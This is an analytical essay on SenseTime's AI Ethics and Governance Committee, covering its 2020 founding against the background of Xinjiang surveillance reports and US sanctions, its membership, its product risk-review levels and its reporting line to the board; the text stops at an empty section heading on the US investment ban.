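# SenseTime's AI Ethics and Governance Committee: founding, membership and place in the company

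## Why SenseTime created an ethics committee in 2020

SenseTime is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that specialises in computer vision, software that recognises faces, objects and movement in images. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, started it in 2014 with colleagues from his laboratory, according to SenseTime's Hong Kong listing application. It sells to shops, phone makers, hospitals, carmakers and city governments. Government work has been a large part of the business. Pandaily's *SenseTime Shrinks Urban Security Unit, Increases Investment in Smart Cars* reports that the "smart city" unit, which mainly provides security systems for the government, earned 2.14 billion yuan in 2021, over 40% of the company's revenue.

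In January 2020 SenseTime set up an AI Ethics and Governance Committee, which answers to the board but is not part of it. In November 2022, when SenseTime described the committee in a report on its ethics practice, the committee had four executives and two outside experts. An internal ethics committee like this is a management body, made up of executives and sometimes a few invited outsiders. The company decides whether it can only advise or can also stop a product. A board committee consists of directors, to whom the full board delegates part of its authority. In a listed company, the stock exchange sets rules for some board committees, such as the audit committee.

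### The events before January 2020

SenseTime's involvement in Xinjiang goes back at least to November 2017, when it formed a "smart policing" venture called Tangli Technology with Leon, a major supplier of surveillance and data analysis there. Most of China's roughly 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live in this north-western region. In 2018 SenseTime sold its 49% stake in SenseNets, another surveillance venture, for what it called business reasons. Hawkins (2020) reports in *Banned, But Not Broken*, an investigation for The Wire China, that a Dutch hacker later found a SenseNets database open on the internet. It held location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, each tagged by ethnicity.

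In April 2019 the New York Times reported on its front page that police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs in cities far from Xinjiang. Its reporter had spoken to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases and procurement documents, according to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). In one city, Sanmenxia, the authorities ran 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs. Almost two dozen police departments had sought such technology since 2018, and the Times named SenseTime among five companies that had worked on it. In the Times text, which Best Practice AI reposted, a SenseTime spokeswoman said she had checked with "relevant teams", who were not aware of any such use. This denial is narrow, because a company that sells through intermediaries may well not know how its technology is used.

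At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold its 51% stake in Tangli to Leon, the first time a major Chinese technology company had pulled out of operations in the region. The sale ended SenseTime's ownership but may have changed little else, since Leon said Tangli would continue with its strategy and that its researchers had mastered the key technologies.

China was also developing its policy on AI ethics in the same months. On 17 June 2019 a national committee of AI and policy experts published principles for "responsible" AI. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* described them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. In July the central authorities issued a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, which they set up in October.

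Megvii, SenseTime's rival in facial recognition, acted sooner. On 8 July 2019 it published AI principles that included a promise not to weaponise its technology (Megvii, 2019). According to Xinmin Weekly, its chief executive, Yin Qi, told a conference a year later that Megvii had become the first AI company in China to form an AI governance committee, also in July 2019. Finet (2020) gives only the year the committee was formed. Megvii was preparing to list in Hong Kong at the time and described the committee in its prospectus. According to Dai, in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*, the committee would brief the board on its decisions, and employees could bring concerns to it in confidence.

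On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which meant that exports to them needed a licence. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including SenseTime and Megvii. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security implicated all 28 in human rights abuses during a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, but it gave no details of any single company's conduct. For most goods, the bureau would presume that a licence should be refused.

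In a short statement dated 8 October, SenseTime (2019) replied that it was "deeply disappointed", obeyed the law wherever it operated, and had "been actively developing our AI code of ethics". A spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the US government had misunderstood the company, and Xu Li, its co-founder and chief executive, had told Bloomberg that SenseTime did not work directly with the Chinese government. But Hawkins found that Xu had acknowledged in September 2019 that police used the technology and bought it through third parties, and that the company had acknowledged working with China's police in a 2018 interview with The New Yorker.

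### The reasons SenseTime gives

In its 2022 report, SenseTime says it created the committee to deal systematically with the ethical risks of AI in data, algorithms and applications, and to respond to national policy.

*商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), SenseTime's handbook on its ethics governance, explains the three levels of risk more fully. Data risks are breaches of privacy, poor training data, and theft or leakage. Algorithmic risks are decisions that nobody can foresee or explain and models that outsiders can tamper with. Application risks include discrimination, misuse and harm to employment. All of these are plausible for a business like SenseTime's. Hawkins describes a 2018 talk at MIT in which Tang showed the number of faces under study growing from 300,000 in 2015 to 200 million by 2017. A company holding data on that many faces had data risks to manage regardless of how the US government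 viewed it.

The policy reason SenseTime gives for creating the committee has changed a little over time. Its 2020 white paper, *AI 可持续发展白皮书* (which SenseTime calls in English its Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development), presents the "AI ethics committee" as a response to the expert committee's principles of June 2019 and lists a company measure under each one. In 2022 SenseTime cited the plan for a national ethics committee. The white paper is better evidence because SenseTime published it within months of the founding, but both policies came early enough to have played a part.

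Neither policy, as SenseTime describes them, obliged a company to form a committee. SenseTime calls a document of March 2022 China's first guidance on the ethics of science and technology. So "responding to national policy" in January 2020 meant following the government's declared direction before there was much to comply with. SenseTime had reasons to do that. The science ministry had picked it in 2018 as one of its national AI champions, and local governments were both customers and sources of subsidy. SenseTime was also not the only company involved in AI ethics. Researchers at MERICS (2021), a German institute that studies China, include Baidu's four principles in their timeline of Chinese AI ethics initiatives, alongside official white papers and risk reports. They also advise European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's rhetoric on AI ethics "with great caution", given its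 use of AI for surveillance. Some of that caution also applies to SenseTime's claim that it acted in response to national policy.

### Sanctions and investors

The other explanation is that SenseTime formed the committee because the United States had just accused it of enabling repression and it needed something to show investors. The committee was founded three months after the Entity List decision, which fits this explanation. SenseTime also had foreign investors to consider, including Fidelity, Qualcomm and Silver Lake, and Fortune (2021) reported that it had been working towards a stock market listing since 2019. Megvii's attempt to list in 2019 showed that such a listing could meet opposition. Investors and activists petitioned the Hong Kong exchange to reject it, and Megvii sent the exchange's listing committee a 600-page document on its "minimal" ties to Xinjiang.

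But the timing proves little, because so much happened in the same half-year, and there is little direct testimony. SenseTime does not mention the sanctions in any of its accounts of the founding, but it would be expected to leave them out whether or not they mattered. The closest thing to testimony is its statement of 8 October 2019, in which it answered an accusation about Xinjiang by pointing to its work on ethics. By then it plainly saw that work as part of its defence, but it did not mention a committee, existing or planned. SenseTime's 2025 handbook lists greater social trust among the benefits of having formed one, which comes close to admitting a concern for reputation, but it does not name the Entity List.

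The best evidence of investor pressure is a comment that Fidelity, a large shareholder, gave Hawkins in May 2020. Fidelity said it recognised "valid concerns" about surveillance in Xinjiang, had kept raising the matter with SenseTime, and had received assurances about the company's "strict compliance procedures". It did not say when it began raising the matter, or that it had asked for a committee. Hawkins found no sign of major American divestment after the blacklisting, and the analysts she interviewed thought US suppliers were finding ways around the export ban. Her reporting contains no evidence that investors threatened to leave unless SenseTime reformed.

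There is also evidence against the idea that SenseTime built the committee mainly for display. In May 2020, four months after the founding, the company gave Hawkins a statement that welcomed a global debate on AI ethics and promised to promote responsible uses. The passages she quotes don't mention the new committee. If SenseTime had created it to answer Washington, the company should have mentioned it first. By December 2021, when the US Treasury imposed new sanctions on it, SenseTime had changed its approach. It told China Daily, in *Chinese AI company objects to blacklisting in US*, that an "AI Ethics Council" of internal and external experts held the business to recognised principles. That statement is better evidence of how the company later used the committee than of why it formed one.

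Megvii's case suggests a broader motive. Megvii had its committee before the Entity List decision, so the decision cannot be the reason for it. When Yin Qi explained the committee in 2020, he described collisions between AI, ethics and the law as "time bombs" that could destroy a company if it ignored them. SenseTime was in the same business and had received the same bad press in April 2019. Most likely, criticism at home and abroad, official policy and Megvii's example were all pushing SenseTime toward a committee by that autumn, and it was already close to forming one. The sanctions may have hurried that step, but this is a guess.

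### What existed before the committee

SenseTime has given conflicting dates for the start of its ethics work, which affects how much the sanctions could explain. In the 2022 report, it dates its first ethics research to 2019, when it also started a library of good and bad AI ethics cases from around the world for its product teams to consult. In the 2025 handbook, it claims to have published AI ethics principles in 2017, on its website and within the company, with the ideas "people-centred, sustainable, controllable".

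The 2019 date is more credible. SenseTime gives it in both documents, and it fits the October 2019 statement. The company gave no month for the library, so the library may have begun before or after the sanctions. The 2017 claim fits poorly with the other evidence. In October 2019 SenseTime was still "developing" a code of ethics, and the code it published in 2020 was structured differently from the three ideas it now dates to 2017. The company may have had a few lines about values on its website in 2017 and later read them as the origin of its present principles.

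Xu Li writes in *AI ethics*, an undated article on the company's website, that the leadership team has "established an internal ethics committee", together with a safety committee and a product committee. He also mentions that a United Nations resource guide has included SenseTime's code. SenseTime (2021) announced that inclusion on 28 June 2021, the month the guide came out, so Xu wrote the article in June 2021 at the earliest. The committee he mentions is almost certainly the one from January 2020, and the article is not evidence of an earlier one.

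### The principles and the mandate

SenseTime published its first full statement of principles, the Code of Ethics, in June 2020 with the Qing Yuan Research Institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its twelve principles fall into four groups: AI ethics, AI that benefits people, AI in industry, and trustworthy AI. Some are general, such as obeying the law and using AI only for well-meaning purposes. Those on data are more specific, saying that a company should tell people why it collects their biometric data, get their consent, and offer an alternative to those who refuse. The white paper warns about bias against particular groups but does not mention Xinjiang.

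SenseTime later reduced the twelve to three principles, which it still uses: sustainability, a human-centred approach and controllable technology. "Human-centred" covers human rights, privacy and the unbiased use of technology. "Controllable" means that humans develop AI, that it serves them and stays under their control, and that those who control it are responsible for what it does. In the 2022 report, SenseTime qualifies this last principle by saying that the main direction is to develop and use technology well, and that one should beware of holding back progress. The principles therefore give a committee grounds to approve a product as well as to restrain it.

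The same report lists six duties for the committee:

- to plan the company's strategy on ethics;
- to review products and control their ethical risks;
- to train staff and spread awareness;
- to build ties with outside bodies that work on AI ethics;
- to take part in writing ethics standards;
- to carry out joint research.

Of the committee's six duties, only the second gives it direct influence over what SenseTime sells, and the last three concern work with universities, standards bodies and government. SenseTime's current website, *AI Ethics and Governance*, gives product review more prominence, describing it as a "core responsibility" that covers algorithms, data and social impact. None of the six duties mentions customers or contracts, although the 2019 accusations were about who used the technology and against whom.

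## Who sits on the committee and how they are chosen

By November 2021, the committee had six members, four of them executives and two of them outsiders. In a report that month, SenseTime described the outsiders as academics who specialise in AI ethics. In the 2022 report it added that the executives had backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics. The company's December 2025 handbook mentions internal and external members, but neither the handbook nor the company's website says how many there are, so the committee's size may have changed since 2022.

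In its 2021 report, SenseTime argued that AI ethics should not be left to a single voice, and that outsiders must therefore hold at least a third of the committee's seats. The committee met this minimum exactly, with two outsiders among its six members. If one of them had left, outsiders would have held only one seat in five. SenseTime does not repeat the rule in the 2022 report, in the handbook or on its website, though it may remain in the committee's internal texts.

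Outsiders hold a third of the seats, which lets them raise objections but probably not block decisions. If the committee decides by simple majority, four executives who agree can outvote the two outsiders. Their four votes out of six would also meet a two-thirds rule. The outsiders could block a decision only if it required a larger majority or the consent of at least one external member.

It is not certain that the committee's people from outside SenseTime vote. SenseTime (2021) called them "external advisors" in its English announcement of the 2021 report. The Chinese report uses "advisor" where it describes the founding and "member" on the next page. Since SenseTime counted them among the committee's six each time, "member" seems the better reading.

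### How an outsider gets a seat

According to SenseTime's website, either the board or at least two internal members can nominate an external member. With four executives on the committee, as in 2022, any two of them could nominate someone without involving the board. The rule does not give this right to existing external members, universities or other outside bodies.

SenseTime does not explain who appoints the nominees or who can end their appointments. The internal members are senior leaders from departments "closely related to ethics and governance", but SenseTime does not explain on its website who picks them or the chair.

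The range of possible outside members seems to have widened. In 2021 they came mainly from universities, think tanks and other third-party institutions that work on AI ethics. The website now lists academia, technology companies and third-party think tanks. Someone from another technology company could bring experience of building products, but might also work for a supplier, customer or competitor of SenseTime. Neither description mentions civil society groups or the people filmed by the company's cameras. This omission matters because SenseTime's worst publicity came from how police used its technology.

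SenseTime did set a standard of independence in the 2021 report. An external member may hold no other post in the company, and may have no relationship with the company or with other members that could get in the way of objective judgement. The outsiders were to give independent opinions on four kinds of matter:

- major decisions on the company's ethics strategy;
- the committee's development plan, and changes to it;
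- the nomination, appointment and removal of the committee's expert advisers;
- other matters required by law or by the company's articles.

Individual products are not on this list, but product review is among the daily duties that SenseTime printed beneath it, so the outsiders may well take part. However, the company did not promise that they would give a separate opinion on a disputed product, nor did it explain what happens if the executives disagree with an opinion they do give.

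### The charter and the external-member policy

Two internal documents, the committee's charter and a policy on external members, should settle most of these points. In the handbook, SenseTime describes the charter as setting out the committee's core functions and rules of procedure, and the policy as meant to bring in different perspectives and protect the independence and expertise of decisions. The company's sustainability report for 2025, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), has nearly the same one-line descriptions.

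Neither text is among the handbook, white papers, research reports and other documents on SenseTime's ethics page. The company's public descriptions of the committee do not cover how long members serve, what the outsiders are paid, how many members must attend a meeting or how the committee votes.

All four details would help a reader judge the committee. An outsider on a fixed term can challenge the executives more freely than one they can drop at any time. A large retainer is more likely to influence a member than a small fee for attending meetings. And without a quorum rule that requires an outsider to be present, the four executives could meet and decide alone. Companies often keep internal rules private, and SenseTime may have good rules on all of this. But it presents the external-member policy as a safeguard of independence, which readers can't check without seeing the policy, and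 publishing a quorum rule probably wouldn't reveal any commercial secrets.

The charter existed by November 2022, when SenseTime listed it together with a group-wide policy on ethics governance. SenseTime did not mention the external-member policy then. That policy may be newer, or the list may have been incomplete, since SenseTime gave the two texts only as examples.

### The people SenseTime names

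Zhang Wang, a vice president of SenseTime, is the only person these documents clearly identify as a member. Zhang is listed as chair in the 2022 report and signed the foreword to the 2025 handbook as chair. Much of the chair's visible work is outside the company. In December 2024 Zhang joined an AI standards committee of China's industry ministry, and in June 2025 became joint head of a national working group on standards for AI governance. A month later Zhang signed a cooperation agreement on AI ethics, education and innovation with Indonesian officials.

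It is less clear who chaired the committee when it began in 2020. SenseTime's 2021 report describes the founding without naming a chair, and its closing pages list Zhang only as a vice president. A year later, Zhang also had the title of chair. The chair may have changed between the two reports, or the first report may have used a shorter title for Zhang.

A ten-person steering panel, separate from the committee, guided the writing of the 2022 report. Its two professors are Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, and Ji Weidong, who heads an institute for law and society at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The other eight members are SenseTime executives, including Zhang, the chief executive Xu Li, the co-founder Yang Fan and the heads of operations and marketing. The committee had only four executives at the time, so at least four of these eight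 did not belong to it, and SenseTime gives a committee title only to Zhang.

Xue and Ji would fit the two outside seats, since both are academics who work on the law or governance of AI. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it. The handbook, which the committee itself published, has a photograph of Ji on a panel at SenseTime's forum in July 2023. The caption gives four of his titles, but membership of the committee is not one of them.

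Xue joined SenseTime's board in December 2021, and SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* still lists him as an independent non-executive director. Under the criteria SenseTime published a month before he joined, an external committee member could hold no other post in the company. If a board seat counts as a post, he could not have been an external member after that date unless SenseTime changed the rule or made an exception.

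The outside members do seem to be more than nominal. Another caption in the handbook mentions an online working seminar of internal and external members in January 2023, but SenseTime doesn't name the participants or report what they discussed.

### Ties between the professors and the company

Xue and Ji are the outside academics SenseTime presents most prominently in its ethics work, whether or not they sit on the committee. The company has close links with both their institutions.

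In March 2021 SenseTime and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded a research centre for computational law and AI ethics, which Ji directs. In its report that November, SenseTime listed ten joint research projects with universities and think tanks, including five with the new centre and two with the university's law school. Some of the centre's projects were on subjects close to SenseTime's business with governments, such as the use of big-data evidence in criminal justice and the risks of governing cities with technology. SenseTime reports that it and the university completed three studies together in 2025, on copyright in generative AI, AI law and policy, and competition problems raised by large models.

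SenseTime's link with Xue's institute dates from April 2021, when the company became a vice-chair organisation of the institute's committee for strategic cooperation and development. SenseTime also listed two joint projects with Tsinghua that year, one of them a report on corporate social responsibility and sustainable AI. SenseTime's own report, on a similar subject, ends with a quotation from Xue, who was pleased that the company was taking steps to contribute to AI governance. He joined SenseTime's board the next month.

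There is a reasonable case for ties like these. SenseTime admits in the 2022 report that it needs outside help because it is a business, not a specialist in ethics research. An academic who has worked with the company for years knows more than an outsider about how it builds and sells its products, and is harder to satisfy with a good presentation. SenseTime also gives scholars cases from practice that they could not easily get elsewhere. A rule that excluded everyone with a link to a large AI company might leave few people who understand the technology. Running a joint centre at a university is also different from drawing a salary from SenseTime.

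But a professor with these ties also has something to lose by criticising SenseTime. The director of a joint centre who tells the company to abandon a profitable product is criticising the centre's co-founder and the partner in much of its research. In 2022 SenseTime was also applying with several universities for state funding for research on ethics, so they shared an interest in the company's reputation. SenseTime lists the joint projects but not what it spends on them, so outsiders cannot tell how much a centre depends on the company. The company benefits from the ties too. In the 2021 report it described its work with outside institutions as a way to stay neutral and objective, and said that this strengthened its position as an industry leader.

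If Ji is a member, his position would be hard to reconcile with SenseTime's own standard, since directing a joint centre looks like a relationship that could affect his judgement. No evidence suggests that either man has softened his advice. The ties are mostly an advantage for an adviser, but a weakness for someone who is supposed to restrain the company. SenseTime uses the same academics to show both that it takes expert advice and that its governance has outside support.

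### The staff and working groups behind the committee

The committee's six members have other jobs, so they need support to run the ethics programme. In 2022 the committee had a secretariat, an expert advisory group and an executive working group under it. By December 2025 SenseTime was describing three levels. The chair and members decide on strategy and approve policy. The secretariat handles daily business, coordinates departments and deals with outside partners. Below it, specialised working groups and a research team carry out projects and develop tools and methods.

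The expert advisory group is missing from both this description and the organisation chart in the latest sustainability report, though it still appears in an undated account on SenseTime's website. The company may have dissolved the group, merged it with another body or left it off a simplified chart. Its absence would matter more if it had included people from outside the company, but SenseTime does not say who the experts were.

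The latest chart does show who makes up the executive working group. It has seven functions:

- AI ethics review;
- AI industry research;
- information security;
- standard setting;
- public relations;
- group operations management;
- representatives of the business groups.

The public relations and business members are less expected than the others, but there are practical reasons to include them. Several of the committee's duties involve training, publicity and outside partners, so it needs people who can communicate. The business groups know their own products and customers, and they will have to carry out whatever the committee decides. But the job of public relations staff is to protect the company's image, so they may see an ethics problem that nobody has noticed yet very differently than a reviewer would, and the business representatives come from the units that earn money from the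 products under review.

The chart doesn't list legal or compliance staff separately, although SenseTime says in the handbook that both were part of the arrangement it set up in 2020. They may work within the ethics review function. SenseTime also doesn't say how many people are in the working group, or whether a business representative steps aside when the product under discussion comes from their own unit.

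## How the committee reviews the business units' products

The flow chart of the review procedure in SenseTime's December 2025 handbook shows only two parties, the business unit that wants to sell a product and an "ethics side", which the company calls the Ethics Team in English. The team is probably the ethics review function in the committee's working group. The committee's own members have no step in the published procedure, and SenseTime does not explain when a product is serious enough to go up to them.

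### From the first ticket to the follow-up

A review starts when a business unit plans a product. The unit logs in to the Safety Operations Center, an online platform that SenseTime also uses for security checks, and opens a ticket for an ethics risk review. It then fills in the design part of a self-assessment checklist. The ethics team uses the answers to assign a risk level from E0 to E4 and to decide what the unit must document during development. If the level is E4, the unit has to change the design or drop the product.

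Before release, the unit supplies the information on the team's list, and the team reviews it and replies. SenseTime's *2025 Sustainability Report* states that only products that pass may be released. If a product fails, the unit corrects the problem or fills in the missing information, and the team reviews it again. On paper, this is the strongest point in the procedure, because the unit cannot sell a product subject to review without the team's approval.

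After launch, the team follows up on all E3 products and some E2 products, which it picks at random or because they need special attention. It reads documents and does user research. The business unit provides the material and helps arrange contact with customers and users. The team then reports its findings, and the unit makes any corrections. SenseTime says it also uses the findings to improve its review standards.

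### The five risk levels

A product's level determines how closely it is reviewed. SenseTime bases the level mainly on the product's effect on the safety of the end product, individual rights, market fairness, public safety and ecological security.

| Level | Which products | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no risk | No machine learning or other AI functions | No ethics review |
| E1, low risk | No significant effect in the five areas | Mainly self-assessment |
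| E2, medium risk | An indirect or potential significant effect | Specialised assessment, and follow-up of some products |
| E3, high risk | A direct effect | Strict review at every stage, and follow-up of all products |
| E4, prohibited | Conflict with SenseTime's ethical principles or with the law | Redesign or abandonment |

SenseTime's scale uses the label "high-risk" only for E3 products, but the handbook and the 2025 report both apply it to E4 products when describing the first stage. This is probably a mistake, but it could confuse readers, because SenseTime allows E3 products on the market after a strict review and bans E4 products altogether.

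A bigger problem is that E1 products get mainly self-assessment under the scale, but the flow chart sends E1, E2 and E3 products through the same review before release. Perhaps the ethics team only checks that the unit behind an E1 product has completed its paperwork. If so, a unit that gets its product classed as E1 can release it largely on the basis of its own assessment. For E2 products, the handbook mentions spot checks and the 2025 report describes a specialised assessment, but these may refer to different stages.

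### An invented example: a face-recognition gate

Suppose a business unit wants to sell an entry gate for office buildings that opens when it recognises an employee's face. (The gate and everything that happens to it here are invented.)

The unit opens the ticket and answers the checklist. It writes that the gate compares faces only with a list of employees, and that the building's owner will ask them for consent. The ethics team then sets the level, relying on facts that the unit supplies. A gate that stores biometric data and decides who may enter has a direct effect on individual rights, so E3 looks right. But if the unit adds that anyone may use a card instead, the team might consider the effect indirect and choose E2. The published procedure does not require anyone to talk to the people who will walk through the gate.

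Before release, the team asks for the gate's error rates, the consent notice and the rules for deleting photographs. In its 2022 practice report, SenseTime describes a tool that tests algorithms on data from real settings, including rare situations, and a platform that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses. SenseTime could therefore check the error rates itself, but it does not say whether the ethics team orders such tests or accepts the unit's results. Suppose the gate fails more often for older employees. The team withholds approval, the unit retrains the model and resubmits, and the team then approves the gate for sale.

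The consent notice is harder to check. The team can read its text, but only the customer knows whether the guard at the door offers a card to someone who refuses to be scanned.

After launch, an E3 gate is certain to get a follow-up, but an E2 gate may not. The unit helps arrange the interviews and has an interest in suggesting satisfied customers. The building's manager may also be happy with a gate that the staff dislike.

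Then a second customer wants the same gate for a housing estate, connected to a police watchlist. The scale sorts products by their effects, which for this gate now depend on the customer. SenseTime may treat the new use as a new product or deal with it when approving the sale, but the published procedure doesn't list a new kind of buyer as a reason to open another ticket. The 2019 reports about police and Uyghurs concerned this kind of use. The unit's own sales staff are the most likely to hear of it first.

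### How SenseTime built the procedure

In the 2022 practice report, SenseTime dates its product review to 2021. That year it also built a system of indicators, to turn its three principles into points that a reviewer can check. Below the principles are 11 second-level indicators:

- freedom from bias;
- privacy protection;
- doing good;
- respect for human rights;
- transparency and explainability;
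- reliability;
- verifiability;
- data governance;
- accountability;
- legal compliance;
- sustainable development.

A chart in SenseTime's *2022 Sustainability Report* (2023) lists the 36 third-level indicators below these. They include express consent, minimal processing of data, unbiased datasets, traceability and a way to shut a system down in an emergency. A reviewer of the invented gate would find most of the technical questions among them. None is explicitly about the customer or the contract, though "technology for good" might cover both. Two concern "special groups", which could mean elderly or disabled people as easily as an ethnic minority.

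According to the handbook, SenseTime has also had the power since 2021 to reject a new proposal, interrupt development, or stop an existing product if an assessment shows that it does not meet the company's principles. SenseTime describes the same power in its 2022 sustainability report, but does not say whether the "we" in "we may reject" means the ethics team, the committee or top management. The 2025 procedure clarifies this for new products by letting the ethics team hold back a release. For products already on sale, it mentions only corrections and improvements, though SenseTime may have left withdrawal to its separate policy on ending sales. It would help to know who decides on withdrawals, since withdrawing a product that earns money is a much harder decision than rejecting a proposal.

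In 2022 SenseTime added the five levels, an ethics risk review group, and "risk contacts" who link the business units with the people who make the decisions. Sorting products by risk made sense for a company of this size. By the end of 2022 it had produced 67,000 commercial AI models, 93% more than a year earlier. One product may contain many models, but no small team could study all of that closely, so it is hard to avoid relying on self-assessment.

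The risk contacts could correct some of the review process's weaknesses, because they are close enough to the business to notice when a ticket leaves something out. How well this works depends on whether they are more loyal to their business unit or to the ethics team. SenseTime does not explain who assesses their work, or whether they can go to the ethics team without their manager's knowledge. The 2025 flow chart does not show the contacts or the review group under those names, and the ethics team has probably taken over the group's work.

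SenseTime may have narrowed its follow-up after launch. In 2022 it said that all its AI products had to go through the review platform at initiation, at release and in operation. Its *Sustainability Report 2024* still describes regular visits to customers or consumers after launch, without limiting them to certain levels. A year later, the company promised follow-up only for E3 products and some E2 products. It may have decided to concentrate on the riskier products, or it may have worked that way all along and described it loosely before. SenseTime also revised its ethics governance policy and clarified the scope of the review during 2024.

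### Evidence that the review has force

All of this describes how the review is supposed to work. To judge how it works in practice, a reader would need to know how many products the team has reviewed at each level, and how many it has rejected or sent back. A low number of rejections would not prove that the review is weak, since units may drop their worst ideas before they open a ticket. Changes to products would be better evidence, especially changes that cost money or delayed a sale. A reader would also need to know whether a unit can appeal and to whom, and how often an executive has overruled the team. The published procedure lets a unit correct its product and resubmit, but doesn't mention an appeal.

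SenseTime gives none of these figures in the ethics pages of its sustainability reports for 2022 to 2025. It does count the ethics standards it has contributed to. There were 27 by the end of 2022, SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2023* lists 33 among the year's key results, and a year later there were 34. The company also reported that it received no complaints about privacy or data leaks in 2022 or 2023. That is encouraging, but people filmed in the street may not know that SenseTime wrote the camera's software, and so would not know to complain to it.

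SenseTime has had the review checked several times. Its *2023年可持續發展報告* (2024), the Chinese version of the 2023 report, describes the first audit. The company's audit department and ethics experts examined whether the review worked in practice and whether its rules were suitable. They found that it was running well and suggested improvements, which SenseTime does not list. In 2024 SenseTime brought in an outside auditor to examine the platform, the standards and actual review projects. An auditor who reads real cases can see whether the team ever refuses anything, so the findings could be valuable evidence, but SenseTime did not publish them or name the auditor. It said only that it would use the findings to improve the process.

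In January 2025 SenseTime also passed a pilot certification for ethics committees, which China's science ministry and market regulator had launched together. A certificate for a management system normally shows that an organisation has suitable rules and follows them. It is an outside check, but it is little evidence that SenseTime made the right decision on a difficult product.

The awards are weaker evidence. In 2022 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance named SenseTime's governance system and algorithm testing tool an excellent case of "trusted AI". In 2024 the alliance's ethics working group named SenseTime an outstanding member, the same year it became one of the group's deputy heads.

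SenseTime comes closest to showing results in its account of SenseNova, the family of generative AI models it launched in April 2023. The committee's annual report for that year, *商汤大模型伦理原则与实践白皮书* (2024), describes tests of five applications. Testers scored the quality of answers from SenseTime's chatbot, SenseChat, and reworded questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent. They also tried to get it to reveal private information or give unacceptable answers on politically or ethically sensitive subjects. Passing the political part presumably means keeping to China's official limits on speech, which is different from protecting users.

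SenseTime says that the models handled risks rather well compared with the main models elsewhere, and that it used the results in further training. It shares the results only with selected recipients, for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to withhold the prompts that made a model fail, since attackers could copy them, but it hardly applies to overall scores. The report does not say whether any of the five applications failed a review or had its release delayed.

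Investors could ask for such figures. Fidelity was raising Xinjiang with SenseTime by 2020, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) reports on a coalition that engages companies on ethical AI, including through investors. SenseTime plans to publish a report on its ethics review and management in 2026 or 2027, as part of an effort to be more open. The report will add little to what the company has already published if it only describes the procedure again.

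### The businesses spun off under "1+X"

SenseTime's reorganisation has also made it less clear which products the review covers. Under the "1+X" structure, the "1" is the core business of computing infrastructure, large models and their applications, including computer vision. The "X" is a group of spun-off companies that work on cars (SenseAuto), home robots (SenseRobot), healthcare (SenseCare), retail (SenseMart) and AI chips. According to SenseTime, each will have its own chief executive, more flexible incentives and its own ways of raising money.

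The 2025 report includes SenseTime Group Inc., its subsidiaries and its consolidated affiliates, and describes the ethics review as the group's. This suggests that the review should cover any spun-off company that SenseTime still controls. But the report's ethics pages do not mention the spun-off companies, and SenseTime does not say whether their products go through the platform or whether the ethics team can hold back a release that one of their chief executives wants.

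Outside investment could make this harder. SenseCare and SenseMart both raised funds in 2025, and their new shareholders will expect a say. If SenseTime lost control of either company, SenseTime's internal rules would no longer bind it unless the two had agreed otherwise. Even while SenseTime keeps control, a chief executive with separate investors and targets has more reason to resist a delay than the head of an internal department.

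Review also matters a great deal in these businesses. Software that helps to drive a car or reads chest X-rays directly affects people's safety, so much of it would probably count as E3. Other authorities check some of these products, which would therefore still have some oversight if there were a gap in the ethics review. Singapore's health regulator, for example, has registered SenseCare's chest X-ray system as a medical device. But a medical regulator mainly checks whether a device is safe and works, and may not check what else a company does with the patients' images.

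## The committee's link to the board and what changed after the 2021 listing

In the 2022 report, SenseTime describes the committee as a decision-making body that answers to the group's board of directors. The board could therefore decide when the head of a business and the ethics team disagree about a product, but SenseTime does not explain in the report which disputes must go to the directors. It also does not explain how often the committee reports or whether its chair can speak to the directors without the chief executive.

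SenseTime's more recent descriptions of the committee do not mention the board. In the December 2025 handbook, the chair and members are at the highest of the three levels and approve ethics policy themselves. Zhang Wang promises in the foreword that the committee will help the company's management and teams make sound, responsible judgements, a role closer to advising management than to checking it.

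The English version of the 2025 sustainability report includes a "Board of Directors" in its chart of the committee, but this is almost certainly a mistranslation and not a sign that the link to the board was restored. The chart in the Traditional Chinese version has labels in both Chinese and English. Its four main parts in Chinese are the chair, the members, the secretariat and the executive working group. The first three match the English labels "President", "Council" and "Secretariat", which leaves "Board of Directors" for the working group. That group's functions, such as public relations and information security, are also staff jobs. The Chinese word for a board of directors does not appear in the chart. The Simplified Chinese text prevails where the versions differ and is the one to check, but the two Chinese versions are unlikely to differ on this.

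The only evidence for the reporting line is therefore one sentence from 2022. That sentence may still be accurate, but an investor who relied on the English chart would misunderstand how the committee works.

### What SenseTime told investors

The *Directors and Senior Management* section of SenseTime's prospectus, issued on 7 December 2021, contains a possible link between the board and the committee. The functions of the independent non-executive directors include serving, "if invited", on a list of committees that includes AI ethics. The rest of the list largely follows the Hong Kong exchange's governance code, so SenseTime appears to have added AI ethics deliberately.

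But this only allowed for a link. In the same section, SenseTime sets out the members and duties of four board committees, and the ethics committee is not one of them. None of the directors' biographies mentions a seat on the ethics committee. The idea is also hard to reconcile with SenseTime's rule that external members may hold no other post in the company, perhaps because nobody compared the two documents.

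In the *Risk Factors* section of the prospectus, SenseTime warned that misuse of AI, by the company or by others, could damage its reputation and business. It cited the European Parliament's call for a ban on police use of facial recognition in public places, although SenseTime had little business in the European Union. The passage does not mention the reports about police and Uyghurs. SenseTime said it had measures against misuse, including policies on data privacy, but could not promise that they would always work. It referred investors to a separate section, "Responsible and Sustainable AI", for more detail. The warning at least gave the directors a commercial reason to take an interest in the committee's work.

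### The US investment ban

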